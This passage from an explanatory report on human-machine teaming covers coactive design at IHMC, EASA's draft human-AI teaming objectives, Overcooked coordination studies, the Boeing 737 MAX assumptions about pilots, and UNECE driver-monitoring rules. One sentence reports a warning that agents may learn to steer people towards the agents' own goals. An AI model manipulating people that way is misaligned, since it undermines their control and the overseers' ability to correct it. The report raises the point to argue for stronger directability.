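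Next, they let the operator play the script one step at a time, with a preview of each action. This made the robot's actions observable and predictable, but an operator who spotted a problem could only abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step, which made the robot's actions directable too.

The robot used an average of ten scripts in each hose run, or 50 in all. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check progress and corrected seven scripted actions. Even so, eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight by trying again, making adjustments or using another approach.

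Those recoveries mattered because the scripts succeeded 42 times in 50, or 84 per cent of the time. If a run needed ten scripts to work in a row, and their failures were independent, it would have about a 17 per cent chance (0.84^10) of finishing without a recovery. The operator's corrections had already helped the scripts reach 84 per cent.

Some of the ratings would be different now. The team thought software would never be as reliable as the operator at recognition, so they left that job to the operator and saved development time. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes later work at the same institute that uses object-detection software to find things for the robot to handle. A specification based on the 2013 table would assign recognition to the operator, even though software can now often do it.

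### Competition results and later uses

Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, and IHMC won clearly:

| Team | Score | Falls | Bandwidth score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 of 60 | 12 | 95 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 | 99 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 34 | 20 | 77 |

The winning robot fell as often as the runner-up, so the number of falls doesn't explain the gap between first and second place. Johnson and colleagues attribute their score to the system's ability to recover from problems. That is plausible, given how often the operator rescued a hose run, but a competition can't isolate the effect of a design method. The teams also differed in their walking software, programmers, operators and practice. IHMC might have won with another method, and Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative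 designer could have come up with the same features without using their method.

Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) report in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the team came first or second in all three phases of the competition. In the 2015 finals, which used real robots, IHMC came second with what The Robot Report called a sliding scale of autonomy, in which the operator could take over when the robot was stuck. The third-placed team used a similar approach. These results support close cooperation between robot and operator, but they don't show that interdependence analysis is the best way to design it.

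A fair comparison would give similar teams the same robot, task and preparation time, and teach the method to only half of them. Nobody seems to have done this. Johnson and colleagues cite their own 2012 experiment, but it showed that design choices can affect performance, not that their method leads to better choices.

The institute has continued to use the method. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (Calvert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) analyses how an operator and a humanoid called Nadia approach a task and open a door. Its chart marked two missing functions in red, each pointing to a specific feature to build. The interface couldn't show the robot's whole body at its destination, so the operator couldn't check for collisions before the robot walked there. It also couldn't calculate whether the robot would be able to reach the object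 from that position.

Their chart used the colours differently from the original tables. Red meant a missing or useless function wherever it appeared, whereas red in a supporter's column of the original tables means only that the supporter can't help. Any project that uses the method should print a key on its chart.

Calvert's dissertation lists observability, predictability and directability among 20 desirable characteristics of a system for controlling robot behaviour. Matt Johnson, the lead author of the original method, sat on Calvert's doctoral committee. These later uses show that engineers who know the method well still find it worth using, but they aren't independent tests of it.

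*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) offers a way to check whether planned relationships occur in practice. It defines interdependence as a pair of actions by different agents, where agent *j* acts first and agent *i* acts *k* steps later:

add(*aⱼ* at time *t*) ⊆ pre(*aᵢ* at time *t* + *k*)

Here "add" is the set of facts the first action makes true, and "pre" is the set of conditions the second action needs. For example, one agent might hand over an onion that the other uses for cooking. The exchange counts as constructive if it contributes to the goal and the agents aren't just passing the onion back and forth.

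A program can count these pairs in a log, which is a useful check on a table of judgements. But the count leaves out much of what makes coupling tight. For example, if one party warns the other to watch a step, the program doesn't count the warning because it isn't a precondition for walking on.

### Levels of automation and a ready-made list

An older way to specify the relationship is to give the machine a level of automation. The best-known scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 so that a system could have different levels for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

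A level of automation leaves out most of what an engineer needs to know, though it is easy to write into a contract. Level 6 could describe a wingman that shows the pilot a map and gives her 20 seconds to object, or one that sounds a tone and gives her two seconds. Johnson and colleagues, who had worked for years on systems that change level during a task, found it hard to decide what to adjust and when, partly because changing one function can affect the rest of the work in ways that are hard to foresee.

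They also object to treating work as a set of separate tasks to assign, because two parties who could divide a job that cleanly would have nothing left to coordinate. This criticism is fair for carrying a load or grasping a hose, but less so for work with plenty of slack, where a clean division may be the best design.

Levels remain useful to regulators, who need a quick way to decide how much evidence to demand. EASA's AI roadmap has four:

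- Level 0 automates information without direct interaction with the user or a link to decisions.
- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 covers systems that cooperate or collaborate with a person and can make decisions or act under human oversight.
- Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time.

The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turns published advice on human-machine teaming into a list of general requirements under ten themes, which a project team then adapts to its own system. McDermott and colleagues, most of whom worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the U.S. government, found plenty of such advice but thought that designers of operational systems rarely used it.

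The adaptation has three steps: interview experts, analyse the interviews and write the requirements. The guide recommends at least three to five experts for each role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. Each interview lasts about 90 minutes. The first half-hour covers the expert's work and current tools, and the rest explores how a machine could help, with questions on topics such as anomalies and improvisation.

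McDermott and colleagues include observability, predictability and directability among their ten themes, but define them differently from Johnson and colleagues. Their definition of predictability includes forecasting how the situation itself will develop. By directability they mean mainly a person's ability to direct the machine, because people are ultimately accountable for what the system does and must be able to stop or override it. A separate theme covers the machine's ability to direct a person's attention. Other themes, such as calibrated trust, have no column of their own in an interdependence table.

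The two methods work well together. Interviews can reveal capacities that engineers would leave out of the table, such as an experienced operator's habit of checking one instrument against another. The table then shows which relationships matter for the task, and the ready-made list helps catch omissions. Neither method supplies the thresholds. McDermott and colleagues call a machine observable when it provides "the needed level of insight", and the project team still has to decide what that level is.

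### Aviation's draft requirements

EASA's 2024 concept paper comes closer to the wording of a regulation. It divides human-AI teaming into cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B). In cooperation, the system helps a person reach their own goal, using a division of tasks set in advance. In collaboration, the two share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and can change their strategy and division of tasks in real time. The agency's example of collaboration is a virtual co-pilot for a single-pilot aircraft. Collaboration is likely to be tightly coupled, although the definition doesn't specify how quickly either party must respond.

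Human-factors objectives, numbered from HF-01, set out what the system should be able to do. Several describe two-way interaction between the system and the user. The system should build its own representation of the situation, including the user's state (HF-01), and strengthen the user's awareness of the situation (HF-02). It should propose a better plan when the user's is poor, and act on the user's refusal (HF-05). It should also be able to change the division of tasks or accept a change to it, as when a pilot hands over radio communication for the rest of the flight (HF-09). HF-10 to HF-12, which apply only to systems that use spoken natural language, cover acknowledging what the user wants and detecting when the user has misunderstood.

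HF-07 calls for a system that can detect poor decisions in time-critical situations, then alert and assist the user. EASA explains that a decision can be judged only against the information available to the person at the time and the goals they had to balance. A tester would therefore still need a record of what the pilot could see, and experts would have to agree beforehand on which decisions count as poor. The accompanying guidance calls for "sufficient time" to act on the system's advice, but gives no figure.

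None of the objectives from HF-01 to HF-12 sets a time limit or an error rate. This is reasonable, because no single number would suit every system the guidance covers, from one that suggests a radio frequency to one that shares a cockpit. But it leaves the applicant to set the numbers. A manufacturer could quote all twelve objectives in its contract with a supplier and still have no way to reject a system that warned pilots too late.

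The concept paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA's rule-making task, set out in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on it. In November 2025, EASA published the first proposed rules, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that they were meant to help prepare for future requirements on AI assistance and human-AI teaming. According to a summary on the website 120magl, the proposed specification on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, calls for explanations during operation, shared situational awareness, changes to the division of tasks and ways to manage errors. These requirements largely follow the 2024 objectives.

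In June 2026 EASA (2026) also published a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds advanced automation, in which the user may be remote or absent. In its September conference paper, the agency still described both documents as proposals. A manufacturer designing a system now can use the 2024 objectives as a checklist, but the final wording is likely to change.

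### From one vague requirement to three testable ones

Suppose a draft contract for an uncrewed wingman contains the sentence "The pilot shall remain in the loop when the wingman changes its route." Suppose also that an interdependence analysis has found that the wingman plans routes well, but sometimes without the pilot's latest reasons for staying where she is. She can correct its plan if she understands it before the wingman turns. The contract could then replace that sentence with three requirements, which are invented here for illustration, as are their numbers.

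1. **Observability.** When testers freeze a simulated flight without warning, pilots shall correctly state the wingman's current route and the reason for its latest change in at least 90 per cent of freezes. The wingman shall receive every change to the pilot's own planned route within 0.5 seconds.
2. **Predictability.** The wingman shall display each new route at least 10 seconds before turning, except to avoid a collision. It shall then stay within 200 metres of the displayed route in at least 95 per cent of route changes that the pilot doesn't alter.
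3. **Directability.** Until the turn begins, the pilot shall be able to reject the new route with a single action. The wingman shall cancel the turn within one second in at least 99 per cent of attempts. If the radio link fails before the turn, the wingman shall keep to its existing route unless it must avoid a collision.

The first requirement counts pilots' answers because a display can show the right route without the pilot noticing it. A supplier could pass a test of the display alone even if the pilot and machine didn't work together.

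The 10 seconds come from adding up the steps in the exchange and leaving a margin. Suppose the pilot needs two seconds to notice the new route, four to understand it and one to reject it, and the wingman needs one more to respond. That makes eight seconds, which leaves a margin of two. If pilots in trials need nine seconds to understand the route, the total rises to 13, and the designer must then give earlier notice or make the display easier to understand.

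The percentages also affect how much testing is needed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the wingman obeys at least 99 per cent of rejections, testers need 299 independent attempts without a failure. For a threshold of 90 per cent, 29 would be enough. A computer can send the wingman 299 rejections overnight, but 299 freezes would take many hours of pilots' time, so the stricter threshold should apply to the machine's response.

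## Why the machine must understand the person

The example contract requires the wingman to give ten seconds' notice, based on an estimate of how quickly a pilot can respond to a new route. That estimate is a simple model of the person. Such a model consists of whatever designers build into a machine, or the machine infers, about someone's state, knowledge, intentions and likely responses. It can be one fixed number or a forecast that the machine revises many times a second. For an engineer's purposes, a machine understands its partner to the extent that this model predicts what she will do.

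In a tightly coupled task, the machine needs to predict what the person will do because its best action depends on her next one, and it often has to commit to an action before she acts. A machine that makes no predictions of its own still relies on its designers' assumptions about how she will respond, because the behaviour they gave it suits some responses and not others. When she responds differently, the machine carries on as designed and she has to do all the adapting.

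The operator may have to adapt to the machine when she is busiest. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of NASA guidelines, cited observations that automation could reduce pilots' workload in cruising flight, when it was already fairly low, and increase it during climbs and descents near airports, when it was already high. Billings wasn't sure whether to blame the automation itself or its complicated controls.

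### Meeting in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot and a nurse meet head-on in a narrow hospital corridor. Both pick a side at the same moment, and they pass safely only if they choose opposite sides of the corridor. The nurse steps to her left 60 per cent of the time (an invented figure). A robot that always goes to her right will pass her safely 60 per cent of the time, and no other fixed rule does better.

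Now suppose the robot can read a cue, such as the turn of her shoulders, that reveals her choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, whichever side she picks. If it follows the cue, it passes safely 90 per cent of the time:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.9

If the cue were weaker, and right only 55 per cent of the time, the robot would do better to keep to the fixed rule, because a poor reading of one person can be worse than a decent guess about people in general.

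The robot could also avoid a collision by stopping, but the nurse would then have to find a way round the robot, which may be impossible if she is pushing a bed.

Adapting to the person can make things worse too. Say the two have just blocked each other, and the nurse switches sides with probability *p* while the robot switches with probability *r*. They get past each other only if exactly one of them switches, which has the probability

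*p*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)

If the nurse switches sides nine times in ten and the robot always switches, they clear the blockage only one time in ten. If the robot stays where it is, they clear it nine times in ten. The robot needs to predict her next move, but by always switching it only adapts to her last one. If both always switch, they block each other forever.

Better prediction doesn't fully solve the problem, because the nurse is also predicting the robot. Each might wait for the other, or each might move because the other seemed to be waiting. A shared convention helps. If everybody in the hospital knows which wall the robots keep to, people can take the other side, and the fixed rule that worked 60 per cent of the time with a stranger works nearly every time. But the convention covers only the cases somebody foresaw. When the nurse has to turn her bed into a room on the robot's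 side, the robot needs to recognise what she is trying to do.

### What the machine needs to know, and what it can know

Billings reasoned that the machine must understand the pilot because the pilot is in authority. Pilots bear the final responsibility for a flight, so they must be in command, and to command they must be involved, informed and able to monitor the automation. Most of the guidelines' first principles therefore concern what the pilot needs from the machine, but two also concern what the machine must know about the pilot. They state that "the automated systems must also be able to monitor the human operator" and that each element of the system "must have knowledge of the others' intent".

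The machine must monitor the pilot because pilots make mistakes too, and it can't recognise a mistake without knowing what the pilot is trying to accomplish. A steady descent is correct if she means to land and an error if she means to stay level. Aircraft makers had already begun to act on this idea. Billings described the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, then entering service, which tried to infer the pilots' intentions in some phases of flight and adjusted aircraft and engine settings to match the recommended procedure. Billings drew the principles from accidents, incident reports and field studies, and didn't test them experimentally.

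A machine can infer a person's intentions only from what it can detect. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed colleagues, some of them highly trained scientists, struggling with a new photocopier. Other colleagues then designed an "intelligent" help system that tried to work out a user's goal and guide her through a plan for reaching it. Suchman explains in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* that such a machine registers only the actions that change its own state. A user could misread an instruction, or talk it over with a friend and decide to try something else, and the help system would detect none of this until she touched the machine. In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman said the system had too little access to people's actions to follow them just by assuming they were carrying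 out a plan.

Suchman's original study, *Plans and Situated Actions*, treats successful interaction as something two parties produce together, by drawing on a situation both can see and by repairing their misunderstandings. Machines now have far better sensors, and language models can interpret much of what people write and say, but machines still have less access to the situation than the person does. An AI agent may read every line a programmer types and still have no information about the phone call in which her client dropped half the project. A designer can apply Suchman's observation by listing the events that would change the person's next action and marking which of them the machine can detect.

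The second challenge in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) is for the machine to model the other participants. It should be able to tell whether its partners are having trouble, whether they are following a standard path, and how they have adapted when a plan was disrupted. The third challenge is for people and machines to be able to predict each other. Klein and colleagues noted that these aims can conflict, because the more a machine adapts to its operator's way of working, the harder it may be to predict, and the more reluctant the operator may become to adapt to it.

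More recent writers have mostly restated the case. Lawless's *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* discusses the pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber car in 2018 and concludes that machines must understand the people they work with as well as inform them. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) cites a mathematical model in which agents could achieve the best joint result only if their goals were aligned and they had something like a theory of mind, the ability to represent what another party believes and wants. It also cites experiments in which people with low spatial ability gained the most when a machine took on more of the work, a difference that a machine would not account for if it gave every partner the same help.

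### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested the argument with agents that learned to cooperate. Programs trained mainly against copies of themselves had already beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft, although they had met few people or none in training. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this worked because the games were competitive. A program benefits when its opponent makes a mistake, but it does worse when its partner makes one, especially if it hasn't allowed for it. In one of their small examples, a program plans for the worst its opponent can do and expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 because the human opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the program counts on its partner to make the best move and expects 8, but they get 1 because the partner makes a different move.

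Their test used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They have 400 time steps to serve as many soups as they can. The researchers designed most of the five kitchens to make coordination difficult, some by leaving little room to pass and others by making the cooks divide the work.

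The researchers compared three ways of training an agent. In self-play, the agent practised with a copy of itself. In population-based training, it practised with a group of other agents that were learning at the same time. For the third method, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, trained a program to imitate the players, and had the agent practise with that program.

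The agents trained without human data did very well with agents of the same kind and far worse with a second model of human play, which the researchers had reserved for testing. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and gave each person one kind of agent as a partner in all five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the two in the other two kitchens. Across all five, their advantage over each of the other kinds was statistically significant. In some cases, they and their human partners outscored two people playing together.

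The differences between kitchens support the explanation that prediction mattered. Agents that had trained with the imitation of human play did less well in the two kitchens where it was a very poor copy. A planning program that was given a human model did well when the model matched its partner exactly, but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly off.

*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains that two *Overcooked* players who head for the same square both fail to move. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually went round in only one direction for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Agents trained with a human model stuck to the shortest route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. In another kitchen, self-play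 agents had learned to use only one of two pots. They waited for a person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the other.

### Practising with many kinds of partner

These results don't show whether the agents needed a model of *people*. An imitation of human play is more erratic than a well-trained agent, so practising with it might just have prepared the agents for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-based training should have had a similar benefit and didn't. But they accepted that sufficiently varied training might recover most of the lost performance.

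Later researchers tried to train agents with more varied partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes one such method, Fictitious Co-Play, in which developers train several self-play agents from different random starting points and save copies of each along the way. Later copies are more skilled than early ones, and copies of different agents have different habits. A new agent then trains with all of them. Strouse and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2021, found that agents trained this way, without human data, scored higher with human partners than agents trained through self-play or with imitations of human play.

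That is good evidence that a machine can work with people without first learning from recordings of them. Learning from recordings also has a weakness. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared human players with learned imitations of them in three of the original kitchens, by how much of the cooking and delivering each player did. The imitations didn't cover the full range of human behaviour. An agent trained only with them may not meet an unusual partner until it is already in a customer's hands.

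The machine must still attend to its partner, because an agent that has practised with a hundred different cooks does well with a new one only if it responds to what that cook is doing. Its model of the person is spread through its learned behaviour and is hard to locate. Later research has made this adaptation more explicit. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* uses a program that learns to generate new practice partners from simulated agents, small amounts of human play, or both. *CooT* (2025) trains an agent to adjust to an unfamiliar partner during the game itself.

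For a buyer, the modeling method matters less than whether the machine predicts its users well enough for the task. But a separate human model is easier to test, because testers can compare its predictions with what people do. If the model is hidden inside a large network, testers have to infer its mistakes from how the person and machine perform together.

*Overcooked* is also a small environment with six possible actions, and the 2019 agents learned each kitchen separately. Agents built on language models start with a great deal of general knowledge about people, learned from human writing. Their mistakes are more likely to be about a particular person, such as whether a programmer has noticed a warning or changed her mind.

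### The pilots that Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a machine's safety can depend on a model of the person, even when nobody thinks of it as a model. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, so Boeing added a function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS followed a fixed rule, so it was automation and not an autonomous system, but its safety still depended on a prediction about pilots.

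NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the U.S. accident investigation agency, sets out what Boeing assumed pilots would do if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. Boeing expected them to readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the ordinary controls. They would then immediately trim the aircraft, resetting the stabiliser so that they no longer had to pull on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. Boeing's assessment allowed them three seconds to respond. These assumptions were consistent with the regulator's guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

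Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but engineers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that could set off MCAS. The test pilots therefore faced one problem at a time. In a real failure, the same false reading would also shake the captain's control column to warn of a stall and produce alerts about airspeed and altitude.

On Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS, an automated flight control system, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, well within Boeing's limit. But he didn't use the trim switches until MCAS had finished, and when it acted again he took eight seconds to use them. Five seconds after each correction, MCAS could push the nose down again. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes, until the crew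 no longer fully countered it. All 189 people on board died.

The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same fault. After several activations they switched off the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS, and they landed safely. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew appear to have used the same switches while the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and later to have turned the power back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The three crews responded differently, and according to the NTSB none responded as Boeing had assumed.

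The assessment was therefore wrong about how pilots would respond, as well as how quickly. The Lion Air captain reacted quickly but not in the way it required, because the alerts gave him several other problems to think about. MCAS also made no use of the evidence from his repeated corrections. It only paused for five seconds each time he pressed the trim switch, whereas a human co-pilot whose captain had reversed the same action 20 times would have realised that something was wrong.

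The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the regulator develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. Boeing announced in 2019 that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, only once in response to a false reading, and never with more force than a pilot could counter with the column. These changes reduced the harm MCAS could do when the pilot didn't respond as expected, but they didn't improve its understanding of the pilot. For a simple function, limiting the harm is often the easier remedy. The case is stronger evidence for testing a designer's assumptions about people than for adding software that predicts what people will do.

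### Training the person instead

People adapt much better than most machines, so it is reasonable to ask why the machine should adapt to the person. Billings argued for keeping pilots at the centre of aviation partly because they can learn from experience and cope with failures that no designer foresaw. In one cramped *Overcooked* kitchen, the self-play agents always took the same path to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in it, and the players learned to keep out of the way. Carroll and colleagues suspected this adaptation was why the human-trained agents had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation.

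A machine that always behaves the same way is easier to learn. If it has only a few users, who get plenty of practice and rarely face new situations, training them may well work better than making the machine adaptive.

Training has limits, though. The *Overcooked* players were free to adapt, but agents trained with a human model still did better overall, although the sessions were short and longer practice might have narrowed the gap. The 737 MAX crews belonged to a highly trained profession with a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but the alerts didn't lead them straight to it. Many people who encounter a machine, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, will never be trained to deal with it. A software update can also disrupt habits that took users months to learn.

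Training also can't give the machine information that only the person has. If a programmer has to report every change of mind to her AI agent, the reporting becomes a job in itself. Klein, Woods and colleagues made controlling this kind of effort their tenth challenge, and thought machines should conform to their operators' needs instead of requiring operators to adapt.

A machine that predicts people well can also steer them. Gupta and colleagues expect agents to get better at steering people towards the agents' own goals, and warn that society will be worse off unless people have clear ways to influence those goals. Directability therefore becomes more important as machines understand people better.

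Designers can sensibly use fixed conventions for frequent, foreseeable situations and reserve prediction for what varies with the person or the moment. In both cases, the specification should state each assumption about the person beside the requirements that depend on it. For the wingman, one assumption might be that pilots will understand a new route within four seconds in 95 per cent of trials, including trials in which a radio call and an engine warning arrive at the same time.

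## How a machine tracks a person's state, knowledge and intentions

The assumption that pilots will understand a new route within four seconds is about pilots in general. A wingman that relied on it alone would treat a pilot who had fainted the same as one who was ready to respond. During a task, a machine may need to know whether its own partner is available, what she knows, what she wants and what she will do next.

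| What the machine needs to know | Signals | Method of inference | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she available? | Hands on the controls, gaze, blinking, posture, speed of response | Compare each signal with a threshold | Taking someone who looks ready to be ready |
| What does she know? | What the machine has displayed, where she looked, what she said | Keep a record of what she could have learned, and when | Assuming she has taken in whatever was on the screen |
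| What does she want? | Instructions, recent actions, the agreed plan | Weigh possible goals by how well each explains her actions | Leaving her real goal off the list |
| What will she do next? | Her likely goal, her movements, her habits | Predict what people with that goal usually do | Expecting a pattern she has just abandoned |

A machine can be right about a person's state, knowledge or intentions and still be wrong about the other two. For example, a car may correctly detect that a driver is awake with her hands on the wheel, but miss that she doesn't know her lane is about to close and that she plans to take an exit the car is about to pass.

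### Driver monitoring rules

Regulators already require cars to check whether the driver is available. A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations for the EU, Japan and other countries, though not for the United States or Canada. Its Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises throughout. Its Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads and the driver only has to be ready to take over.

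UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the car to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where she is looking. The car can use the position of her head if it can't read her eyes. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. If she keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h, the car must respond by these times at the latest:

| Time since she looked away | What the car must do |
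|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Warn her to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Give a stronger warning that includes sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Instruct her to take over the steering immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begin its response to an unavailable driver, which ends with the car stopping |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds. Manufacturers can choose shorter times. The limits are longer for a driver who takes her hands off the wheel but keeps watching the road. The car can wait up to ten seconds before the first warning, another ten before a stronger one, and ten more before it must treat her as unavailable.

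The first major amendments to Regulation 171 became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). As drafted in UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), they let a car stop prompting the driver to hold the wheel on motorways, at speeds up to 130 km/h. In this mode, the limit on looking away falls with speed, from 5 seconds at 60 km/h to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The car must also warn a driver whose gaze hasn't moved for a long time. If the driver ignores the warnings until the car begins its response to an unavailable driver, the assistance switches off for at least 30 minutes.

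Regulators adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The amendments strengthen driver monitoring and cover manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, both away from motorways and during hands-free driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new features would bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to fix faults in the last one, which didn't really answer the question.

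The EU has separate rules on drowsiness that apply even when drivers aren't using any assistance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (European Commission, 2021) covers drowsiness at speeds above 70 km/h. Cars can estimate it from signals such as small, erratic steering corrections. They must warn a driver at level 8 or above on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, where 8 means that staying awake takes some effort. UN regulators adopted an international version in 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026).

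A second EU rule covers distraction. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, explains that cars must warn a distracted driver after 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, and after six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The 3.5-second limit can be extended to five seconds in exceptional situations. The rule requires cars to detect only long looks towards the driver's lap or feet, so a driver reading a phone mounted on the dashboard might get no warning. Both EU rules require the car only to warn the driver, not to take over or stop.

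Mütze, of the road safety group the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), thinks five seconds is far too long. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glancing away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A two-second limit would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also produce many more warnings, including for drivers who were about to look up anyway. Drivers who find a monitor annoying may defeat it, as some have done by hanging a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand.

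A driver monitor also has to work for every driver. In 2022 a Chinese motoring blogger complained that his car kept mistaking his small eyes for sleepy ones. Sunglasses, unusual posture and darkness cause similar errors. A manufacturer should therefore report false alarms and missed warnings separately for different groups of drivers, because a monitor that performs well on average can be nearly useless for some of them.

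Insurers or employers could also use data from a camera pointed at the driver's face. The EU's General Safety Regulation limits this for drowsiness and distraction warning systems, which may keep only the data they need, must process it within the system and delete it immediately afterwards, and may not share it with third parties. Cars with automated lane keeping have to store some records, because investigators may need to establish whether the car or the driver was in control. A log of when the car asked for help and when the driver responded is enough for this, without video of the driver's face.

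### Handover and the time it takes

In an automated car, the driver's availability matters most when the car needs to give control back. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how this handover must work:

1. The car treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signals, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, have each shown that she is available within the past 30 seconds.
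2. If the signals fall short, the car warns her immediately. After 15 seconds at most, it asks her to take over. It also asks if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her seat belt.
3. The request combines a visual signal with sound or vibration, and the car shuts off any entertainment on its own screens. Within four seconds the request must become stronger and include vibration.
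4. She can take control by holding the wheel, provided the car confirms that she is paying attention, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors.
5. If she doesn't respond, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" ten seconds after the request started, or immediately after a severe failure. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

When the car can predict an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if she doesn't. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it must prompt her more than half a kilometre ahead.

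Average takeover times suggest that ten seconds is more than enough for most drivers to take over from automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were quicker when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

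A safety limit has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. Some would probably have been faster in an emergency, but a driver who needs 20 seconds to put down a laptop and understand the traffic may then grab the wheel before being ready to drive.

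A driver who has taken hold of the wheel may not yet have steady control of the car. In another simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed up to about 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation switched off. A handover requirement should therefore set separate time limits for the driver's first response and for stable driving. Both limits should hold for a high percentile of drivers, such as the 99th, and for drivers who were busy with something else.

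*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, raises a similar concern about the broader UN rules for automated driving adopted in June 2026, warning regulators not to underestimate the demands on users who are expected to supervise these systems. According to UN News (2026), the new rules require automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must keep monitoring real-world performance after cars go on sale. Unlike simulator studies, that monitoring could provide takeover times from drivers who have used the same car for a year and no longer expect to have to take over.

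### Eyes on the road and what the driver knows

Regulation 171 acknowledges that driver monitors detect physical signs and can't directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged in driving. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) cites this limitation as its main objection to the latest amendments, which rely heavily on gaze when the driver's hands are off the wheel.

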